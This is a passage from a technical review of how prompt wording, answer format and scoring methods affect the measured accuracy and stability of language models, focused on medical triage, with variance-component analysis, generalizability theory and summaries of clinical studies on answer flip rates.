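The patient-style wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the models had to give a letter, but lowered it by 1.9 points when they answered freely. A tester who used only one format would therefore have been wrong about the direction of the wording effect in the other. Both differences are small, however, and the significance tests treated all 360 combinations of model and vignette as separate evidence even though the six models saw the same vignettes. The best-supported result is the 5.7-point gap between letters and free text for the same patient-style message (p = 0.0001).

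A language model wrote the patient-style messages under instructions to keep every fact. A physician who hadn't seen the models' answers then checked all 60 messages against the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that changed the content or the urgency. Four of these softened signs of urgency, two weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one was told by a relative, and one added "I don't have labs". Without this check, differences in the models' answers to about one message in eight could have been mistaken for effects of wording.

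The scoring affected the results for the four emergency vignettes. In free text, half their labels were C, one level below D, and none were lower. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scorers often labeled this advice C because the scale has no level for same-day care outside an emergency department and they were told to ignore contingency advice. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

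A keyword search found conditional advice like this in 60% of the 720 free-text answers, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. A real patient could reply with a glucose reading and get firmer advice, but the test ended after one message. According to DHInsights, OpenAI made a similar objection to the original study, saying that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations with follow-up questions.

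Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the free-text answers and disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to patient-style messages. That is well above the 3.1-point difference in accuracy between these answers and those to the original prompt. A physician labelled a small sample with many difficult answers, and agreed with at least one scorer about what the model had literally recommended in all 15 contested answers. But the level the physician considered appropriate fell within the accepted range for only 6 of the 15. Much of the apparent scoring error was disagreement about the reference answers.

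### What the dispute leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues state that their design can't fully separate a change in the recommendation from a change in how it was scored. Each format produced a new reply, so the models may have given different advice when they had to choose a letter. Two models scored the free text, while software read the letters directly. The original prompt also asked for an explanation, which the patient-style letter prompt forbade.

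Ramaswamy and colleagues did not appear to have replied publicly to the replication by early December 2026. The patient-style letter results were no worse than the results with the original wording, which gives little support to their argument that clear vignettes are a best case. But the patient-style messages kept every fact, and real patients often leave facts out.

The replication is good evidence that the 51.6% is not a stable property of current models. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers never tested that product. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies on the variants they used. The asthma vignette without objective data also remained a problem in every format. Even with the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. In free text, they recommended it in 1 of 6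 runs with the original wording and in none of 12 with the patient-style wording. The physician who checked the answers doubted that D was the only defensible answer for this patient, who could still speak in full sentences. The original three physicians had chosen D based on asthma guidelines.

Forcing a model to answer with a letter can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to three small open models. Free text was 16.7 points more accurate than letters for Gemma 3 4B, but 10 points less accurate for Gemma 3 12B. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. While a model was processing the patient's message, the classifier could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats, but it did worse at the point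 where the model chose its letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how the model selects an answer, at least in small models.

### When the options give hints

A list of options can also make a question easier. The seven models in *ROUNDS* (2026) averaged 76.9% on medical questions with answer options and 57.0% when they had to name the diagnosis themselves. Li and colleagues found that hiding the options lowered accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA but by only 3.9% on the harder MedXpertQA. Reliability on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will be reliable when it answers in prose.

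Changing the answer format can affect individual cases more than the averages suggest. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on difficult cases with real medical images. Six cases appeared both with answer options and as free-text questions. Of the 42 pairs of answers, 16 passed in only one format, 10 in free text and 6 with options. One neck case accounted for 6 of those 16 pairs. Each system answered each version once, so some of these changes may be sampling variance.

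### Scoring answers by meaning

Many reports of prompt sensitivity rely on software that scores answers by a fixed rule. On multiple-choice tests, this software often picks the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, without reading a reply. If the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", the probability that the reply starts with "B" may be a poor guide to what the model would have answered.

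*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the sensitivity disappears when another model scores the reply by its meaning. The researchers ran seven models on six tests, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and labels but not the questions. For Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 with this scoring.

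The model rankings also became steadier. In this table, 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated on average.

| Test | Fixed rule | Scored by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

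The first three rows compare the same four open models, and the last compares all seven. On MATH, scoring by meaning made almost no difference because the fixed rule already recognised different ways of writing the same expression. But small mistakes in a fixed rule can distort the results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that an early version of their own software couldn't handle bold type and similar formatting, so it wrongly recorded over-triage for models that formatted their answers.

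Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. That holds for average accuracy on most of their tests, but many individual answers still changed when people did the scoring. For each test, people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers to a question were all right or all wrong for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, which has the hardest science questions. On the other 48%, whether Gemma-2 was right depended on the template. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling variance probably explains little of this.

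The study also used small or older models and never reworded the questions, so it doesn't show how much a model's answers would change if patients described the same symptoms differently.

### When the scorer is also sensitive to wording

A scoring model's labels can also change when someone rewords its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five scoring models five versions of each set of instructions, with almost no randomness in sampling. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when the models repeated the scoring with identical instructions, but averaged between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task, when the instructions were reworded. Ten people who scored answers using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

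Some rewordings may have changed the standard. For example, a clumsy reply might meet the standard in one version, "understandable", but fail the one in another, "clear and easy to comprehend". But the people saw the same rewordings and still agreed more than the models did.

Rewording the scorers' instructions affected the conclusions more on some tasks than on others. When the scorers marked factual answers from four models, the models' positions in the ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between two versions of the instructions. In one dialogue test, the ranking never changed. On tasks with more than two possible scores, the original instructions produced the majority score in only 44% of cases, partly because 41% of cases had no majority. By late 2026, most of the scorers were well behind the most capable models. Subasic and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, but measured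 how often the two agreed, which doesn't show how sensitive GPT-5.1 is to rewording.

Changes to the text being scored can matter as well. *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, the study that added fillers and discourse particles to text, used its four models as scorers. They had to decide whether each of 3,822 passages favoured one person, favoured another, or was neutral. The researchers then added typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation. At the level closest to real messages, these flip rates compare each scorer's labels before and after the change:

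| Scorer | Missing punctuation | Typos | Typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

Typos turned 240 of Llama's neutral labels into labels that favoured someone, and did the reverse only twice. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 30 and 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers didn't have people check that the altered passages kept their meaning, but they changed only spelling, punctuation and fillers.

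Errors like Llama's are a particular danger in a test of rewordings. If the scorer is given the patient's message as well as the model's reply, typos in the message may change the label even when the advice is the same. Giving the scorer only the reply is safer. If it needs context, it should get the same neutral description of the case every time.

### How scoring errors distort a flip rate

Suppose there are two triage levels and the scorer mislabels a share *e* of replies at random. Two replies with the same recommendation then get different labels with probability *q* = 2*e*(1 − *e*). If the true flip rate is *f*, the measured rate is

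$$m = f(1-q)+(1-f)q = q+f(1-2q)$$

If 6% of replies are mislabelled, a model whose advice never changes would appear to change it in 11.3% of comparisons (*q*). A true flip rate of 10% would be measured as 19%.

Using the same scorer for the retest baseline removes the added *q*, because it appears in both rates. But the difference between the rates is still multiplied by 1 − 2*q*, so a true excess of 10 points would be measured as 7.7. If the scorer makes more mistakes on replies to some wordings than to others, as Llama might, subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for those differences.

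### Finding the source of a change

Three checks, in this order, help a tester find out where a change came from.

1. **Keep the wording fixed and vary the format.** Send Dana's message 1 several times with a forced letter, with a letter plus an explanation, and in free text. If the level changes between formats by more than it does between repeats, the format or its scoring is responsible. For lettered answers, the tester can also reorder or relabel the options, as *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) does, and check individual answers as well as overall accuracy.
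2. **Keep the format fixed and vary the wording.** Use the format that patients will actually see, and compare the flip rate with the retest baseline for that format. If the advice comes in prose, a result from forced letters is no substitute.
3. **Rescore a sample of the saved replies by hand.** Include pairs whose label stayed the same, because scoring can hide changes. The person scoring should not see the patient's wording or the original label, and should record what the reply recommends before judging whether it is right. Because the replies are the same ones that the software or model scored, any difference in the labels must come from the scoring.

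## Estimating how much each source contributes

A tester who finds a flip rate above the retest baseline knows that wording matters, but not how much it matters compared with the other reasons answers vary. A hospital with money for another thousand test calls needs this comparison to choose between more patients, more wordings and more reruns. The comparison requires an estimate of each *variance component*, the part of the total variance that comes from one source.

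### Splitting a right-or-wrong outcome

Score an answer *Y* = 1 if it is right and *Y* = 0 if it is wrong. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the variance of *Y* into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(E[Y\mid c]\big)}_{\text{between cases}}+\underbrace{E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_w(E[Y\mid c,w])\big]}_{\text{between wordings of a case}}+\underbrace{E_{c,w}\big[\mathrm{Var}_r(Y\mid c,w)\big]}_{\text{between runs of a wording}}$$

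Here *c* is the case, *w* the wording and *r* the run. Suppose a test has two patients and two wordings, and the model gives the right answer with these probabilities:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Patient B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The patients' averages each lie 0.15 from the overall average of 0.85, so the variance between cases is 0.15² = 0.0225. Patient A's two probabilities each lie 0.2 from their average and patient B's are identical, so the variance between wordings is (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02. An answer that is right with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.09, 0.25, 0 and 0 for the four prompts, so the variance between runs is their average, 0.085. The three variances add up to a total of 0.1275.

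That total is also 0.85 × 0.15, because the variance of a right-or-wrong score depends only on the overall accuracy. Two models with the same accuracy therefore have the same total variance and can differ only in how much of it lies within cases and how much between them. Models X and Y from the earlier comparison were both right 80% of the time, so each has a total of 0.16. All of model X's variance lies within cases because its errors were spread evenly over all the cases, while all of model Y's lies between cases because it was always wrong about the same 20% of them.

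A tester can get the same components from disagreement rates. The chance that two answers to the same prompt disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance. The run component is therefore half the disagreement rate between repeats. The wording component is half the difference between that rate and the disagreement rate between different wordings. For Qwen-3 8B, Faghih and colleagues found disagreement rates of 6.6% between repeats and 17.2% between wordings. These give a run component of 0.033 and a wording component of 0.053, so wording produced about 62% of the variance within a question.

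### PVAP and Brittlebench

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used a two-part version of the split. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems and put the versions of each problem in one "bucket". The proportion of variance attributable to paraphrasing (PVAP) is the average variance within buckets divided by the total variance. They also reported consistency, the chance that a model gets two versions of a problem both right or both wrong, which is 1 minus twice the average variance within buckets.

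On one set of problems, the language model RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%, which gives a PVAP of about 38%. On another set, a program that only counts words and short phrases had a consistency of 100%, and therefore a PVAP of zero, but its accuracy on these two-option questions was 52.4%, barely better than guessing. A low PVAP, like low noise, doesn't show that a model is accurate, so PVAP has to be reported together with accuracy.

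These models are now outdated, but one result still matters to anyone who generates rewordings by machine. RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones in three of four sets. Some of that gap may be justified, because Srikanth and colleagues let people add small details. For example, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon", which would fail a check against a fact sheet.

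In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied the split to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several from the Llama and Qwen families. They paraphrased benchmark questions, deleted or split words, and added typos, stray spaces, personas, emotional phrases and padding such as rows of quotation marks. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in whether answers were correct for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

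Romanou and colleagues call this component an upper bound because they ran each altered question only once, so it also includes any variation between runs. In the two-patient example, running each prompt once would combine the 0.085 from runs with the 0.02 from wordings, and wording's share would appear to be 82% instead of 16%. They assumed that near-deterministic settings kept the variation between runs small. This is plausible, but they had no repeated runs to check it, and the assumption is weakest for the two commercial models.

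### Generalizability theory

The split above involves only one model. Generalizability theory extends this split to tests that vary several things at once. Researchers in language testing have long used the theory to estimate how much a student's mark depends on the marker, the task and the occasion. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, adapts it to language models that give ratings.

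The tester first names the *object of measurement*, the thing the scores are supposed to tell apart. In triage, that is each patient's case. Patients differ in urgency and should get different scores, so variance between cases is the signal.

The *facets* are the conditions that the tester could have chosen differently without making the test worse. In tests of language models, these are usually the prompt wording, the model and the run.

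In a *crossed* design, the tester then puts every case to every model in every wording, with one or more runs of each combination. Without crossing, the tester can't separate level noise from stable pattern noise. The score on run *r* of case *c*, in wording *w*, from model *m*, is

$$X_{cwmr}=\mu+\nu_c+\nu_w+\nu_m+\nu_{cw}+\nu_{cm}+\nu_{wm}+\nu_{cwm}+\varepsilon_{cwmr}$$

where *μ* is the overall average and each *ν* is a departure from it due to one source or a combination of sources. For example, *ν<sub>w</sub>* is how much wording *w* shifts all cases (level noise) and *ν<sub>cw</sub>* is how much further it shifts case *c* in particular (stable pattern noise). The last term, *ε*, is the variation between runs, together with anything the model leaves unexplained. Standard statistical software can fit this equation as a *mixed model*, which treats each *ν* as a random draw and estimates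 the variance of the draws.

The components then predict how reliable a score would be if the tester averaged it over *n<sub>w</sub>* wordings, *n<sub>m</sub>* models and *n<sub>r</sub>* runs. The relative error variance contains everything that can change the order of the cases:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{cw}}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cm}}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cwm}}{n_wn_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_wn_mn_r}$$

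The absolute error variance adds the shifts that affect all cases alike:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}}=\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{wm}}{n_wn_m}$$

Each gives a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1, the signal divided by the signal plus the error:

$$\text{relative}=\frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}}\qquad\qquad\text{absolute}=\frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{\text{abs}}}$$

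The relative coefficient is enough if a nurse uses the scores only to decide whom to call first. If patients above a fixed score go to urgent care, the absolute coefficient is needed, because a wording that adds 5 points to every score sends more patients there without changing their order.

### A worked example with simulated data

Kishore's tutorial applies the method to data that Kishore simulated from known components, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any real model. In the invented study, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models rate how appropriate each message is, from 0 to 5, under four versions of the instructions, with five runs of each combination. That makes 7,200 ratings, with these estimated components:

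| Source | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cases (the learners' messages) | 1.089 | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Wordings | 0.053 | 0.016 to 0.996 |
| Models | 0.077 | 0.020 to 4.136 |
| Case × wording | 0.052 | 0.041 to 0.068 |
| Case × model | 0.154 | 0.126 to 0.191 |
| Wording × model | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.052 |
| Case × wording × model | 0.072 | 0.064 to 0.083 |
| Runs and unexplained | 0.108 | 0.104 to 0.112 |

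A quirk of a prompt's wording or of a model repeats every time that prompt is rerun on that model, so it looks like signal. A researcher who only did such reruns would typically find an agreement of .93 between runs and call the ratings highly reliable. If such quirks count as error, the relative error variance for a single rating is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = .74. The absolute coefficient is .67.

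The same components show what more calls would buy:

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per case | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |

Five reruns require more model calls than two wordings on each of two models but help much less, because rerunning shrinks only the last component. Even unlimited reruns would leave the relative coefficient at .80.

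These figures apply when the tester wants to generalise to other models. A hospital that has bought one assistant can treat the model as *fixed*, so the case × model component counts as signal instead of error. With Kishore's components, one wording and one run on a fixed model give a relative coefficient of .84. Five reruns raise it to .90, and four wordings raise it to .96.

The .96 is for a score averaged over four wordings, but Dana sends only one message, so the figure for her is .84. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, also recommends reporting the coefficient for a single wording of a scoring instruction, because a system in use has only one.

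Zhu also warns that any such coefficient depends on how varied the cases are. If the case variance in Kishore's example were half as large, the .74 would fall to .59 even though the model had not changed. Conversely, a test set full of obvious emergencies and obvious colds will make a triage assistant look dependable because the cases differ so much. Evaluators should therefore report the wording components alongside the coefficient.

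A high coefficient can also hide an error that all the wordings and models share. Kishore built one into the simulation by making the models rate longer messages higher. Every additional 9.5 words or so raised the models' rating by 0.23 points relative to the human raters'. Because every combination of wording and model had this bias, the analysis counted its effect as variance between cases, or signal. The correlation with the average human rating was still .88, so it didn't reveal the bias either. The bias showed up only when the difference between the models' ratings and the human ones was compared with message length.

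### Total evaluation error

Developers mostly publish an average over all cases, with a margin of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that the usual margins are far too narrow. His framework, which he calls total evaluation error, fits a similar mixed model with temperature as an additional factor. It treats cases and wordings as random samples from larger populations, and models and temperatures as deliberate choices. Without the terms for models and temperatures, the variance of an average over *N* cases, *V* wordings and *R* runs is

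$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_c}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_w}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cw}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{r}}{NVR}$$

The naive standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*N*, ignores the second term. This matters little in a small test. As *N* grows, the naive interval shrinks towards zero width, but the second term does not shrink if the test uses only one wording. The interval therefore converges on the accuracy under that wording, which may differ from the accuracy under wordings in general.

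Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on average, and its accuracy varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 100 cases, the naive 95% interval contains the average accuracy over all wordings about 92% of the time. With 1,000 cases it does so about 70% of the time, and with 10,000 only about 30%.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. He had language models score the replies in place of the voters. Naive intervals based on one scoring model and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. The corrected intervals stayed at 95% or above. In his data on safety ratings and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

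Whether that makes the naive figure wrong depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. The corrected interval allows for wordings and scoring models that nobody tested. Messing accepts that it is too wide for a conclusion about only the wordings and scoring models that were tested. In the safety data, terms involving the choice of scoring model made up 73% of the variance, so wording was not the main source.

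### Half of the variance, or under 3%?

Messing's estimates are much lower than Brittlebench's, but both can be right because the two studies reworded different things and divided up different variances. Messing found that the average effect of wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the safety data, and that all the terms involving wording together contributed 2.7% on MMLU. Brittlebench attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the input.

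Messing varied the instructions but not the questions. For MMLU he used four versions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. He had also written a fifth, but it mistakenly left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on and were cut off. He excluded it because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off replies as wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70% instead of 2.7%, which would have put his result on the other side of the dispute.

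*Brittlebench* altered the questions themselves, sometimes drastically. Its default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of being misspelt. On average over six benchmarks, the worst of the word-level changes, such as typos and deleted words, lowered each model's accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points and every other model's by less than 1.2. The published "half of the variance" pools all the kinds of change, so it is not an estimate for equivalent rewordings like Dana's. The share for paraphrases alone could still be substantial, because changes in both directions cancel out in an average.

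The other difference is between the variance of one answer and the variance of a benchmark average. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% and the components in the second column below. The last column shows what each contributes when a tester averages 200 cases in four wordings, with one run of each:

| Source | Variance of one answer | Share | Divided by | Share for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
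| Cases | 0.0800 | 50% | 200 | 76% |
| Wordings | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 4 | 5% |
| Case × wording | 0.0699 | 44% | 800 | 17% |
| Runs | 0.0100 | 6% | 800 | 2% |

Wording accounts for 44% of the variance in single answers but only about half that share of the variance in the average over 200 cases, even though the model's behaviour is the same. Nearly all of the variance from wording comes from the interaction between case and wording. Each wording helps on some cases and hurts on others, and these effects largely cancel out in the average.

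Messing's figures are shares of the variance of an average, and his averages also covered several models. If rewording the instructions changes one model's answer to one question, his equation counts that change in a residual term, which the 2.7% excludes. The "less than 0.5%" for safety ratings is even narrower because it covers only the effect a wording has on all the scoring models together. Differences in how those models reacted to the same wording contributed another 12.4%. The papers used different models and different prompt changes, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

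A buyer comparing the average accuracy of two assistants needs the last column. Dana gets a single answer, so the first share describes her risk. A report that wording contributes 3% of the variance in a benchmark average shouldn't reassure her.

Even for single answers, the share of variance explained by the prompt isn't a fixed property of a model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4% of the variance in their number. Some of the prompts told the model to adopt a creative persona or to avoid obvious ideas, so they changed the instructions and not just the wording. Researchers should therefore report the outcome and the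 list of prompts with any such share.

### How many wordings, models and runs to buy

Three or four wordings are enough to show that wording has an effect but not to measure its average size. A variance estimated from *k* wordings rests on *k* − 1 independent differences. If the effects of wordings follow a bell curve and nothing else adds error, the 95% interval for the true variance runs between these multiples of the estimate:

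| Wordings tested | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |

The interval in Kishore's example, from 0.016 to 0.996 for an estimate of 0.053, is of this kind. Real data also give wide intervals. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons under three prompting strategies, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. They estimated that the strategy alone explained 2% of the variance in the error, with an interval from 0 to 58%. Zhu simulated 200 studies that each put 210 answers to a scoring model in three wordings. Although the true conditions were the same in every study, the absolute coefficients in the middle 90% of the studies ranged from .667 to .988.

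A small set of wordings measures the case × wording component much better, because every case adds information about it. With Kishore's four wordings and 120 cases, the interval for this component is 0.041 to 0.068. It is usually the component that matters most for single decisions. The narrow interval assumes that untested wordings are about as disruptive as the tested ones, and Messing's fifth prompt shows that this may not hold for every wording.

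Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, which are easier to add than models. A tester with only three models should usually treat them as fixed and limit the conclusion to those three. Adding models also doesn't remove the errors they share. Hardy and Kim found that the models' ratings were more similar to one another than to expert observers' ratings.

Messing advises starting with a small crossed pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use, then putting the estimated variance components into the formula to see where extra spending helps most. In his safety data, going from one wording and one scoring model to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going to five wordings and eight runs, with the same three scoring models, cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, spending the budget on three runs of each question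 in one wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the planned design did.

A hospital testing one assistant could reasonably run 100 cases in ten wordings each, once per prompt, and then rerun 200 of those prompts chosen at random. This takes 1,200 calls, compared with 3,000 for running every prompt three times. The tester uses the repeated prompts to estimate the run component, then subtracts it from the variation between wordings. If cases account for most of the uncertainty in the average, the rest of the budget should go to new cases. If a few cases produce most of the case × wording variance, testing more wordings of those cases will show how serious the problem is, but the tester should leave these extra calls out of the overall average.

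### Scores, yes/no outcomes and triage levels

For numerical scores, a tester can do the subtraction by hand. In the earlier worked example, case A averaged 50, 40 and 60 under its three wordings, a variance of 100. Each average came from two runs, one 2 points above it and one 2 points below, so the variance between runs is 8 and the variance of a two-run average is half that, or 4. Subtracting 4 from 100 leaves a wording variance of 96, which gives a standard deviation of 9.8 instead of 10. The correction is tiny here, but with noisy runs it can remove most of the apparent effect of wording.

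The subtraction has to use variances, not standard deviations. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models questions from a values survey, varying the random seed and then the wording. They added the two standard deviations and compared the sum with the spread between models. The sum was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise, but they did so deliberately to get an upper bound, so 49 is also an upper bound.

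Yes/no outcomes can be analyzed on a probability scale or a log-odds scale. An ordinary mixed model fitted to zeros and ones uses probability, so its components match the law of total variance and are easy to explain. But when a language model is nearly always right, no wording can raise its accuracy much, and the components shrink for that reason alone. A logistic mixed model uses log-odds, on which a fall from 99% to 97% is more than ten times as large as a fall from 60% to 58%. When Messing refitted the MMLU data this way, the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Probability is the better choice for the main result, because what matters to patients is how often decisions are wrong, and the logistic model can serve as a check.

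Triage levels fall between the two. Numbering them 1 to 5 treats the step from self-care to a routine appointment as equal to the step from an emergency department to an ambulance. Kishore suggests checking such results against an ordinal model, especially if many scores are at either end of the scale. An ordinal model assumes only that the levels have an order. A simpler approach is to turn the five levels into a yes/no outcome by splitting them at the boundary that matters clinically. For Dana, the outcome is whether the assistant recommends urgent primary care or anything more urgent.

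## What clinical studies have found

Few clinical studies estimate variance components. Most report a flip rate or an agreement score, and each uses different cases and a different kind of rewording, so the results are only roughly comparable. How often answers change seems to depend heavily on the model. Small open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, change about one medical answer in eight when someone rewords the question. The large commercial models of late 2025 and early 2026 mostly changed their answers less often, but there is less evidence on them.

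### Exam questions

The 16 open models that Alkaeed and colleagues tested have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Seven are general models and nine had extra medical training. Each had to pick one of five letters, with no random sampling. The results varied widely between models:

| Range over the 16 models | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 42–80% | 29–72% |
| Flip rate | 7–16% | 7–17% |
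| Questions that some wordings got right and others wrong | 18–34% | 15–37% |

The changes clustered in certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% of the DiagnosisQA questions correctly in their original wording and had a flip rate of 7%. Each question had about nine rewordings. If every rewording had the same 7% chance of changing the answer, the answer would have changed at least once for about 48% of the questions the model originally got right, or 38% of the whole set. Only 20% of the set actually switched between right and wrong. A hospital that finds this pattern in its own test can look for what the cases with changing answers have in common.

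Medical training did not make the models steadier. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven general models with medical versions of the same family and size, on both question sets. Only one of the 14 differences in flip rate was significant at the 5% level: MedQwen2.5 7B's flip rate on MedQA was 5 percentage points higher than the general Qwen2.5 7B's. With 14 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such result about half the time. Medical training can raise accuracy without improving stability. Qwen3 8B Biomedical had the highest accuracy on MedQA, 72% against 56% for the general Qwen3 8B, but it also had the largest share of questions (37%) that it answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

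A hospital can't rely on a model's confidence to identify answers that are likely to be wrong. On MedQA, Qwen2.5 3B assigned an average probability of 90% to the answers it chose, but only 40% of them were correct. Across the 16 models, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA. With so few models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

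Using abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice usually had little effect. Reframing questions and using lay language did more damage, which is a problem for a public health assistant because its users rarely write like clinicians.

When Alkaeed and colleagues ran the eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at full precision instead of in compressed form, flip rates ranged from 3% to 14%. In 13 of 16 comparisons, compression increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others, by up to 8 percentage points. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to models that reason before they reply.

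*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) drew more alarming conclusions from weaker evidence. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, all old or small by 2026 standards, on 100 questions from a medical exam set. He replaced medical terms with synonyms or restructured the sentences, then scored how closely each reply resembled the reference answer. On one similarity measure, GPT-3.5's score fell from 92 to 89 with synonyms and to 87 with restructuring.

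The paper's conclusion describes a fall in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but those numbers closely match the table's share of *valid* replies, not correct ones. Some substitutions also changed the meaning. For example, "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) became "stethoscope". The study has no flip rate or retest baseline, so it can't show how often rewording changed a diagnosis.

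### X-rays

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,000 chest X-rays. Half the X-rays were normal and half showed one of five abnormalities. Each came with its written clinical report, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether an abnormality was present. The researchers worded the question in four ways: plainly, as a role-play, as a formal consultation request and as a checklist.

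They measured agreement between the four prompts with Fleiss' kappa. When only two answers are possible, pairwise disagreement can be at most (1 − κ)/2, a ceiling reached when yes and no are equally common. The table gives that ceiling in brackets for the seven models with results from both of the study's main experiments. The researchers swapped images and reports between patients in one experiment and added old reports in the other.

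| Model | Swapped images and reports | Added old reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 (12%) | 0.96 (2%) |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 (12%) | 0.95 (3%) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.80 (10%) | 0.79 (10%) |
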